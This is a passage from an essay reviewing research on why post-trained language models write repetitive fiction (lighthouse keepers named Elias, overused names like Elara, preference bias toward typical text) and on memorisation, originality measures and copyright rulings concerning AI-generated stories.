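The base model wrote far more anger and disapproval than the human authors did, and training reduced both to well below the human level. Sadness and fear did not fall in the same way, and the final model wrote slightly more of each than the human authors did. The story of Sam and the stuffed lion likewise has plenty of grief, but hardly anyone in it is angry with Sam.

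The base model's figures may be misleading. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words a sentence, compared with 16 for the authors, and each sentence received one label, so longer sentences had more room for an emotion. Some of the trained models' "neutral" sentences may also convey emotion, since models tend to show it through the body, and the classifier could easily label a hand tightening on a cup as neutral. It labelled about two thirds of test sentences correctly.

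The style figures compare one model with many authors, which is also a problem in StoryScope. Li and colleagues avoided this by also comparing the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. The spread among these continuations fell to 83 per cent of the base model's after training on instruction examples, and to 37 per cent after preference training. This comparison uses no human text, so the model itself had become more repetitive.

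The base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction too, its spread of style for *The New Yorker* dropped from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. Its CV rose slightly, from 0.093 to 0.100. The instruction can therefore explain much of the early loss of stylistic variety, but not the steadier topic jumps or the later losses. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues likewise found that the markers that format a chat make a model's stories more alike, even at high temperature. Li and colleagues saw the narrowing at a temperature of 1.2, which is above the model's own setting.

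Li and colleagues found that the human source text made little difference to the final model's style, which matters to anyone hoping to steer a model this way. On the measure of stylistic distance they used, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, but the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart, even though the prompt asked it to keep each story's style and voice.

The final model departed further from the emotional range of the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors had already worked on, than from that of the amateur stories. Training therefore seems to do more than trim excess and make the prose consistent, as a good editor would. Assistant versions of three other models also wrote more evenly and with less surprise and conflict than their base versions. Nobody asked readers whether they found the continuations flat, so the study measures regularity and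 provides no direct evidence about quality.

### Elias in the lighthouse

A much simpler experiment shows how much the writing narrows when a prompt asks only for a story. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave five versions of "Write a story" to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo. They collected 1,000 stories per model for each version, or 20,000 in all, and 88.3 per cent of the stories contain at least one word from a set of eleven.

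"Lighthouse" alone appears in 51 per cent of the stories and "keeper" in 48 per cent. The names are Elias (27 per cent), Mara (17 per cent) and Elara (13 per cent). The other six words are occupations such as clockmaker, baker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the machine stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

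OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the eleven words. The words are rare in the web text and books that the base model learned from. They are more common in the stories used for post-training, but even there "Elias" occurs only 53 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. About 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.8 per cent, contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0 per cent in the instruction examples to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the data for the last stage.

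This suggests that the later stages may be responsible, but doesn't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred story of each preference pair. If the rejected stories contain just as many, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour lighthouses. A better test would be to retrain the model without the 3,000 stories.

Hamilton and Mimno suspect that safety contributes to this narrowing. Much of the remaining post-training fiction is fan fiction about other people's characters, or contains crude humour or sex. A model that has learned to avoid all this may fall back on harmless stories, such as one about a lonely man tending a lamp. They leave this question for future work.

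### How preferences favour the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a more general mechanism. If the people who compare answers for post-training share the taste for the familiar that helps explain the appeal of kitsch, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

reward = quality + α × log p(text)

Here p(text) is the probability that a base model gives the text, and α is the strength of the bias. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

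Training on such a reward changes the model's probabilities to

new p(text) ∝ p(text)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose that a model has three equally good ideas for a story, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The favourite has taken over, though nobody thought it the best. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, except that here the change is built into the model.

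A small bias toward more probable answers does limited damage on factual questions, because quality usually decides between the answers. In fiction, many answers are equally good, so the bias decides between them. But the pairs came from a general set of assistant answers, not stories, and a more probable answer may also be clearer, which is a good reason to find it helpful. The size of the bias for fiction is still unknown.

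Preferences also can't fully explain the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues had successive checkpoints of another model, Tulu 3, continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed. The base model scored 45 per cent, the model trained on instruction examples 21 per cent, and the model trained on preferences 11 per cent. The largest drop came before any preference training. In OLMo, too, the topic jumps had already become steadier before preference training.

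### Rewarding difference

If training causes the narrowing, developers could change what it rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) is an early attempt to reward variety while keeping quality. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related method, Diversified DPO, which weights each preferred answer in training by a score for how different it is, so that a good unusual story influences the model more than a good conventional one.

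*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) presents DivLM, a method designed specifically for stories. The researchers first trained a small base model on novels and stories, then added 60 per cent of the difference between the original base model and its assistant version so that it would follow instructions. They then had the model write ten stories for each prompt and rewarded it for spreading them over nine genres, three tones and three styles, and for not reusing names, but only if a story met a minimum standard.

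On 100 prompts from Reddit, ten stories by the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B assistant covered an average of 1.9 genres, and after DivLM they covered 3.4. The average distance between stories for the same prompt rose from 42 to 76 per cent of the distance between human stories. For Gemma 2 9B it rose less, from 42 to 60 per cent. Three readers per set also rated DivLM against two earlier methods on scales from 1 to 5.

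| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity Quality Optimization | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Diversified DPO | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DivLM | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Diversified DPO scored badly because hardly any of its stories were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained it themselves on their own data, so its inventors might get better results. The result is still a warning that broken stories can score as varied on distance-based measures.

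DivLM rewards the kinds of variety its designers listed. A model could earn the reward by telling one plot as a comedy, a horror story and a romance, with new names each time. The increase in distance suggests that more than the genre labels and names changed, but the reward does not require different endings or a different order of events.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Creative Priming* that rewarding a model for an original story makes it more likely to write the same story again. They leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to write a short text, the primer, that goes into the prompt. The second model is rewarded when the answers are good, unlike the usual ones and unlike one another. On average, 22.8 out of 64 answers to a prompt met all these conditions, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the writing model directly. With primers,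 four commercial models not used in training gave at least 4.5 times as many distinct answers. The prompts were general, so the gain may be smaller for full stories.

### Asking for five answers

Most people can't retrain a commercial model, so Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the prompt. Their method, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five stories, each with its probability, and draw from those. Their explanation is that a model trained to give the most typical answer gives the most typical story when asked for one, but the most typical answer to a request for a range of stories is a varied set.

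*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of the underlying problem. A model choosing among options that should have been equally likely gave the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. It could describe the even spread but could not produce it one answer at a time.

An ordinary prompt for stories beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story in which a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one in which the last star goes out, and one in which a DJ collapses mid-song. People compared pairs of texts and rated the variety within each pair from 1 to 4.

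| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but hardly helped for stories, where adding probabilities did help, although 0.3 points is a modest improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on short questions the method did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. The probabilities may therefore matter less than having the model's earlier answers in its context as it writes the next one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method lowered quality a little, though less for larger models. The larger models avoided the loss when the method had them reason first or continue over several turns.

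### When banned names come back

Names are the easiest habit to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared eight ways of writing, including an ordinary request, in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Every ordinary story had to include five given pictograms in order. Their measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same name:

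repetition = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of named characters, and c is how often each name occurs among them. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the result is 12/90, or 13 per cent. The ordinary stories averaged 7.3 per cent.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's twenty most-used names helped, but the models then began to repeat other names. Gemma often used Hemlock instead, and a version of Gemma that developers had trained to avoid overused words often used Fitzwilliam. The bans also led the models to use more invented names. In the German stories, the share of names that appear in a register of real ones fell from 43 to 9 per cent.

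The most effective method has the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names already used and rejects any set that contains a frequent one. Repetition fell by 95 per cent, to 0.4 per cent, while the share of real names stayed fairly close to the original level. Blanks and proposals alone reduced repetition by 89 per cent, so the counting added only six percentage points. It mattered most for the models with the strongest favourites, because without it a name such as Elara remained the most frequent for the whole run.

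Readers did not find the stories more creative when the names were better. Three readers, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. Compared with ordinary stories, they preferred the new names in six of the eight comparisons that produced a winner, but found the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance. Replacing a repeated name such as Elara removes a pattern that readers notice after several stories, but it doesn't change the plot.

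### Whether human premises are a remedy

A premise taken from a human passage is a ready-made primer that gives the model a subject it would not have produced on its own. A model given a premise about a drunken father on a park bench, for example, will rarely write about a lighthouse. A large collection of passages supplies thousands of such premises with almost no extra work.

The name study comes closest to testing whether a varied stimulus makes the stories more diverse. Without the pictograms, the stories became more alike whatever the researchers did about names. Their average similarity rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38 to 71 per cent. Even five small pictures made a considerable difference, and a premise contains more information than five pictures. But the share of near-duplicates was still 38 per cent with the pictograms, so a varied stimulus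 only partly solves the problem.

How much a premise varies the writing depends on what it contains. It nearly always specifies the subject and the main character's situation, and usually the central conflict. Klinge and colleagues told their extracting model to leave out names. This stops the source from leaking into the new text, but it also leaves the writing model to choose the names, which is where Elara comes from. Someone who wants more variety could add names from a register.

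Models mostly keep to a default structure. Most of StoryScope's machine stories had no subplots, however varied the premises, and in Sedaghat Payam's comparison a change of premise affected the time order least. This is partly because a summary rarely mentions that a story runs backwards, so the model tells it forwards, as most people would.

Endings depend on the length of the premise. A 120-word summary may include the human author's ending, which the new story then repeats. A nineteen-word premise leaves the ending to the model, which may write something like Sam's flicker of resolve. Style is the least likely to change. Li and colleagues' final model had up to nine tenths of a human story to imitate and still wrote in much the same style for all three collections, so a one-sentence summary in a model's own prose is unlikely to change the style more.

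An obvious next step is to extract these features too, and to specify in the prompt that the story starts after the accident, drops its main thread halfway and ends without a reconciliation. Such directions can affect the result, as they did in Lei and colleagues' television scenes. Researchers could also take the subject from one passage and the order of telling from another, which would give far more combinations than there are passages. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large scale, or compared the endings a model writes from human premises with those it writes when asked only for a story.

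## Whether the new text is original or a copy

A premise extracted from somebody else's story has the same subject as that story. Whether the new text is a copy depends on how much else from the story the premise includes, and on how much of the story the model memorized in training.

### What can carry over

A new text can take its subject, plot, order of events, imagery and wording from its source. A short premise supplies little beyond the subject, while a detailed summary can supply nearly everything except the wording. For example, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much language models memorize from books, GPT-4o wrote its own version of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* from a summary meant to be half as long as the passage. The table compares this example with the story of Sam and the stuffed lion.

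| What the new text owes | Sam's story, from 19 words | GPT-4o's *Coraline*, from a long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A parent's guilt over a lost child | A girl explores her new home |
| Plot | The drinking and neglect | All the main events |
| Order of events | Nothing | Almost all of it |
| Imagery | Perhaps the bottle | The terriers, the mouse circus, the smelly toadstools |
| Wording | A few words of the premise, which were GPT-4o's own | Names and some short phrases |

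In GPT-4o's version, Gaiman's "very old house" becomes "a brooding mansion", and in the rose garden "petals whisper secrets". Anyone who knows the book would recognise the passage at once, although almost none of its sentences are Gaiman's.

Even a close retelling departs from the original where the summary is vague. In Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, Marianne eats chocolate spread from the jar with a teaspoon and then holds the jar out to Connell. The summary mentions only that she offers him some, so GPT-4o has her spread it on a slice of bread.

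*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of how well models handle Urdu, scores several of these kinds of borrowing separately. A judging model breaks the original story into four to eight plot beats without names, such as a thirsty animal finding water it can't reach. It then counts how many beats recur in the new story in the same causal order. If at least 60 per cent do, the stories share a plot. Theme, characters and ending have their own thresholds. The judge also labels each new story "plot reproduction", "partial inheritance" or "original". A story is original if it shares only a title or a broad topic with its source. GPT-4o's *Coraline* would clearly be plot reproduction. Sam's story is harder to place, but it has the same kind of parent and the same guilt as Railton's, so "partial inheritance" seems more likely than "original".

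The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. With five beats, a plot counts as shared if at least three match, but a judge that split the story into six beats might reach a different result.

### Original compared with what

Sam's story is fairly original compared with Railton's, but probably not compared with everything in GPT-4o's training data, since dead children with golden curls and fathers with whiskey bottles are common in fiction. Conversely, a faithful retelling of a very strange story would seem original compared with the training data, because few other texts have that plot. StoryScope's rarity scores can't detect this kind of copying, since the retelling would still be far from most of the collection.

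The simplest way to look for copying is to count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Russell and colleagues checked whether each machine story shared a run of 13 words with its human source, using stories paired with the wrong sources as a baseline. They also looked for longer, nearly identical stretches. The strongest evidence of copying involved famous stories such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *Heart of Darkness*. The models had received only a premise and had not been fine-tuned, so most of the shared wording presumably came from memorised training text. Excluding the suspicious stories moved the classifier's score for telling human from machine stories only from 93.18 to 93.23 per cent, so copying doesn't explain that result.

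Counts of shared wording need a human baseline too. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), a study of product reviews, the reviewers' own texts contained 58 exact matches although they reviewed different things. The larger problem is that n-gram counts don't detect paraphrase. GPT-4o's version of *Coraline* copies the whole scene but would pass most tests of wording.

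To measure originality against the training data, researchers need to be able to search that data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore uses OLMo and Pythia, whose training data is public. It counts the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the data. Random words would do very well on this measure, so the study combines it with a score for quality:

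novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

If novelty is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, a page of gibberish that scores 0.95 for originality and 0.1 for quality has a novelty of 0.18. A decent story that scores 0.5 for originality and 0.7 for quality has a novelty of 0.58. Outsiders can't calculate this for text from GPT-4o or Claude, because measuring originality requires comparing the text with the training data, which the developers keep private.

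New wording is also a doubtful guide to creativity, because an author can tell a new story in ordinary phrases and a model can describe a sunset in a new combination of words. In their review of earlier work, Thennal D K and Hatzel cite a study in which professional authors scored 66.2 per cent higher than language models on a measure based on n-grams, and a later one which found that such measures don't match experts' judgments.

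*Echoes in AI* (2025) measures plot instead. A model receives the beginning of a story and writes several alternative continuations. A judging model then checks whether each continuation contains a plot segment like the one in the original, ignoring names, specific objects and dates. If six out of ten do, the segment's "echo" score is about 0.6. The story's overall originality score, called "Sui Generis", falls most when a segment echoes after only a short beginning, because the model then produced the same idea from little context.

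This measures how predictable a plot is to a model, which isn't quite the same as whether anyone copied it. A person who independently has an obvious idea gets a low score. If the model has memorised a highly original story, its continuations may repeat the plot and make the story look predictable. Ignoring specific objects is sensible when comparing plots, but some stories depend on an object, such as the one in which the investigator's discovery would be an ordinary car crash if the year of the Corolla were left out.

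### What the model already remembers

A writing model may reproduce a source passage it has not been shown, because it may have memorised the passage in training. Researchers who withhold the passage usually assume that any overlap comes from the premise or from chance, but Liu and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, none of which had been used in the fine-tuning. The models reproduced up to about 90 per cent of some books, and the longest unbroken stretches ran to more than 460 words. They also reproduced text by authors whose work was not used in the fine-tuning at all, so that text must have come from the models' original training.

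The percentages give the share of a book's words that lie in a run of at least five words that a model reproduced exactly, not counting phrases already in the summary. Five-word runs often match by accident. When the researchers compared books with text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, coverage averaged 11 per cent. When the text had been written for the same book, coverage averaged 35 per cent in one experiment and 49 per cent in another.

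The figures also combine a hundred attempts at each passage, so no single answer contained half a book. Most of the matches were short. In the experiment that averaged 49 per cent, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, so very roughly 11 per cent of a book was in longer runs. In the other experiment, longer runs made up only about 4 per cent. Some books were copied far more than average. GPT-4o reproduced more than two thirds of *Coraline* in runs of over fifty words, and popular books were generally copied more than obscure ones.

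Texts from GPT-4o without the extra training covered 7 per cent of the books, less than the fine-tuned models' texts covered of unrelated books, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. On this evidence, an ordinary assistant that receives a plot summary mostly writes its own sentences. It may still have the books memorised, though. Liu and colleagues also tested both released versions of a large Llama model, the base model and the assistant. The base model reproduced far more text than the assistant, which suggests that post-training suppresses memorised text without erasing it.

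#### Whether the summaries gave the text away

The summaries were long, kept names and followed the order of the original sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the models reproduced more when a summary contained more of its passage. They measured the overlap between summary and passage in four ways, such as the share of the passage's content words and the share of its proper nouns that the summary repeated. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, none of these measures predicted the longest stretch that the model reproduced. The largest correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

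This makes it unlikely that the text came from the summaries themselves. It doesn't show whether the length of a premise matters, because all the summaries had the same target length relative to their passages. Klinge and colleagues' premises were much shorter and contained no names, so they might trigger far less recall, but nobody has tested premises of nineteen words in this way.

The models also often reproduced text from a different part of the book than the summary described. For GPT-4o, 40 per cent of the reproduced stretches longer than twenty words came from a different part. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. Researchers who compare the new text only with its source passage will miss such cases, so they should search the whole book, or preferably many books.

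Hiding the source from the prompt therefore doesn't remove what the model learned of it in training. For a recent or little-known story and an ordinary assistant, hiding the source probably prevents copying well enough, at least of the wording. It is less safe for a famous story, as Russell and colleagues' results show, and much less safe for a fine-tuned model. This matters for the models fine-tuned on a single author's books, which produced the excerpts that trained writers preferred to human ones. Liu and colleagues describe those excerpts as non-verbatim, but warn that people who use such models may unknowingly publish sentences that the author has already written.

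### Ideas and their expression

Copyright law in the United States protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. To win a case, an author must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of it that copyright protects, according to Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. Two people who independently think of the same story don't infringe each other's rights. Copying would be hard to deny with an extracted premise, because a model produced the premise from the source, so most disputes would be about similarity.

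In fiction, expression can include a plot with enough particular events, a developed character or a detailed setting, as well as the exact words. Courts set aside elements that any story of its kind would contain, known as *scènes à faire*. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes the "more discerning observer" test for whether two works are substantially similar after stock themes and characters are excluded.

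A theme such as a parent's guilt is an idea, and anybody may use it. The nineteen words about Railton's story are almost certainly an idea too, because thousands of different stories would fit them. A 120-word premise with a named heroine and an ending is closer to expression, and a summary half as long as the passage, with the events in order, may well count as expression. No fixed word count separates ideas from expression. OpenAI has argued that not every summary infringes, and MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* reports its example, "The butler did it". The example is persuasive because those four words contain almost nothing that belongs to the book's author, even though they state its most important fact.

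### Rulings on summaries and imitations

The main American ruling on this point came in a lawsuit that George R.R. Martin and other novelists brought against OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for sequels. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused OpenAI's request to dismiss that part of the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein found that one detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* conveyed the feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He also found that a jury could consider an outline for an alternative sequel too similar because it used Martin's setting, plot and characters.

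The outline described events that Martin never wrote, but new events don't make a text independent if it keeps the original's characters and world. By the same reasoning, a new story written from a premise that names Martin's characters would be riskier than one written from a premise about rival families fighting over a throne.

Stein had earlier allowed ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, which mostly repeated facts and differed from the articles in style, tone and length. Anyone may use facts, but a novelist invents the "facts" in a novel, so a summary of it takes more of what the writer created.

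Matthew Sag, a law professor, objects strongly to the ruling in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*. He warns that it makes short summaries of popular fiction likely to infringe unless they are protected by fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and that thousands of Wikipedia articles are at risk. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* extends the worry to schoolchildren's book reports. The worry is reasonable, but the ruling is narrower than this suggests. Stein decided only that a jury could find the texts similar, and expressed no view on fair use. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on the blog chatgptiseatingtheworld, also points out that Stein considered most of the other examples much less detailed than the two about Martin's books.

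#### Fair use

The same court must now decide whether training the models was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models "learn" from books and don't reproduce them, while the authors and publishers call the training unlicensed copying that leads to competing products. The two sides finished their written arguments in late November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein had yet to rule.

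Much of the argument is about how to look for copying. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the authors' expert obtained 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, while logs from Microsoft's Copilot contained none from 202 titles. Both findings can be true, because the expert was trying to extract text and the logs record what users usually receive. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions. That would favour ordinary chatbots, but it might not help a company that sells a tool for expanding plot outlines, since its customers would normally use it that way.

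Earlier rulings on training left this question open. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge decided in June 2025 that training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, partly because the authors had presented no evidence of harm to their market (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). Liu and colleagues observe that in this case and a similar one against Anthropic, nobody had shown that the models reproduced the authors' books. They think evidence that the books are easy to extract could change the outcome, because readers might use the copies instead of buying the books. But their own experiment required fine-tuning, so a court might reasonably ask how many readers would fine-tune a model to get a novel.

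#### Copying through an intermediate text

A ruling that did not involve fiction raises the question of whether copying becomes lawful when it goes through a description of the original. On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court upheld a decision against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool. ROSS had used material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points in court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

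ROSS lost even though it used derived material, so a new text written from an extracted summary of a novel may still count as a copy of the novel. The court also held that copyright can protect the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that this misapplies "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are hardly any other ways to state the idea. Merger would also matter for short premises, since there are few ways to say that a father's neglect leads to the loss of a child. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, so any application to machine-written fiction is a guess.

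#### Germany and Britain

A German case concerns imitation more directly. Weber (2026), in *Marc-Uwe Kling und Carlsen Verlag verklagen OpenAI wegen Urheberrechtsverletzung*, reports that the author Marc-Uwe Kling, the illustrator Astrid Henn and the publisher Carlsen sued OpenAI in Munich in August 2026 over *Das NEINhorn*, a popular picture book about a unicorn that says no. Carlsen alleges that a simple request for a new NEINhorn story produces one whose essential creative elements are hardly distinguishable from the original's. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Carlsen gegen OpenAI*, users also get a cover, the publisher's logo and an invented ISBN. Copying of the logo should be easy to prove. The story is a better test of the law because it may put an existing character in a new plot.

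Courts also disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. A British court decided in 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion doesn't store the pictures it was trained on. A Munich court decided the opposite in 2026 about the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also loses some of the original but still counts as a copy. They found that both the memorised songs in the model and the songs it produced infringed copyright. If other courts apply this reasoning to novels, a model that has memorised one could infringe copyright before it generates any text.

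### Writers have always borrowed

The obvious defence of machine writing is that human writers also borrow from existing works. Shakespeare took the story of *Romeo and Juliet*, including most of the plot, from a poem by Arthur Brooke, and *West Side Story* took it from Shakespeare. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Lemley and Casey that the law should hold people and AI to the same standards. On that view, a model that receives only a theme is doing what a novelist is allowed to do.

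The comparison with human writers holds for themes and short premises. Railton doesn't own the subject of parental guilt, and it would be odd if a person could write about it freely but a machine couldn't. It also doesn't matter much that somebody extracted the premise from a particular story, because human writers get ideas that way too.

The comparison is weaker for memory, though less so than it may seem, because people also copy without knowing it. In 1892, when Helen Keller was eleven, readers noticed that her story "The Frost King" closely resembled one by Margaret Canby. Someone had apparently read Canby's story to her years before, and she did not remember it. But Keller had retold the story, and very few people could recite four hundred words of a novel without realising they were quoting. Fine-tuned models have reproduced passages that long from books by many authors.

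Another difference is that Shakespeare had Brooke's poem and could decide where to depart from it, for example by shortening the action from months to a few days. A model that works only from a premise can't answer, parody or deliberately depart from a source it hasn't seen. Sam's story differs from Railton's in many ways, but only because the premise left so much out. This may not matter to a reader who likes the result, but it weakens the claim that the model has reworked the story as a playwright does.

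Scale also matters. A novelist may rework a few borrowed plots in a lifetime, while the StoryScope researchers produced more than 50,000 stories from about 10,000 human ones. Together, those stories can compete with the originals even if none is a copy. Sag's brief calls such market-wide harm speculative, and Microsoft has told the court that print sales of 125 of the authors' older books fell more slowly after ChatGPT appeared than before. That comparison isn't very informative, because a book's sales often drop fastest when it is new and then level off, regardless of AI.

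Someone who writes with a model may never have read a book that the model copies from, so they may not recognise a copied sentence as Keller's readers did. They could search for the most distinctive sentences before publishing, but this would find only copied wording. To notice a copied plot, they would need a reader who knows the original.
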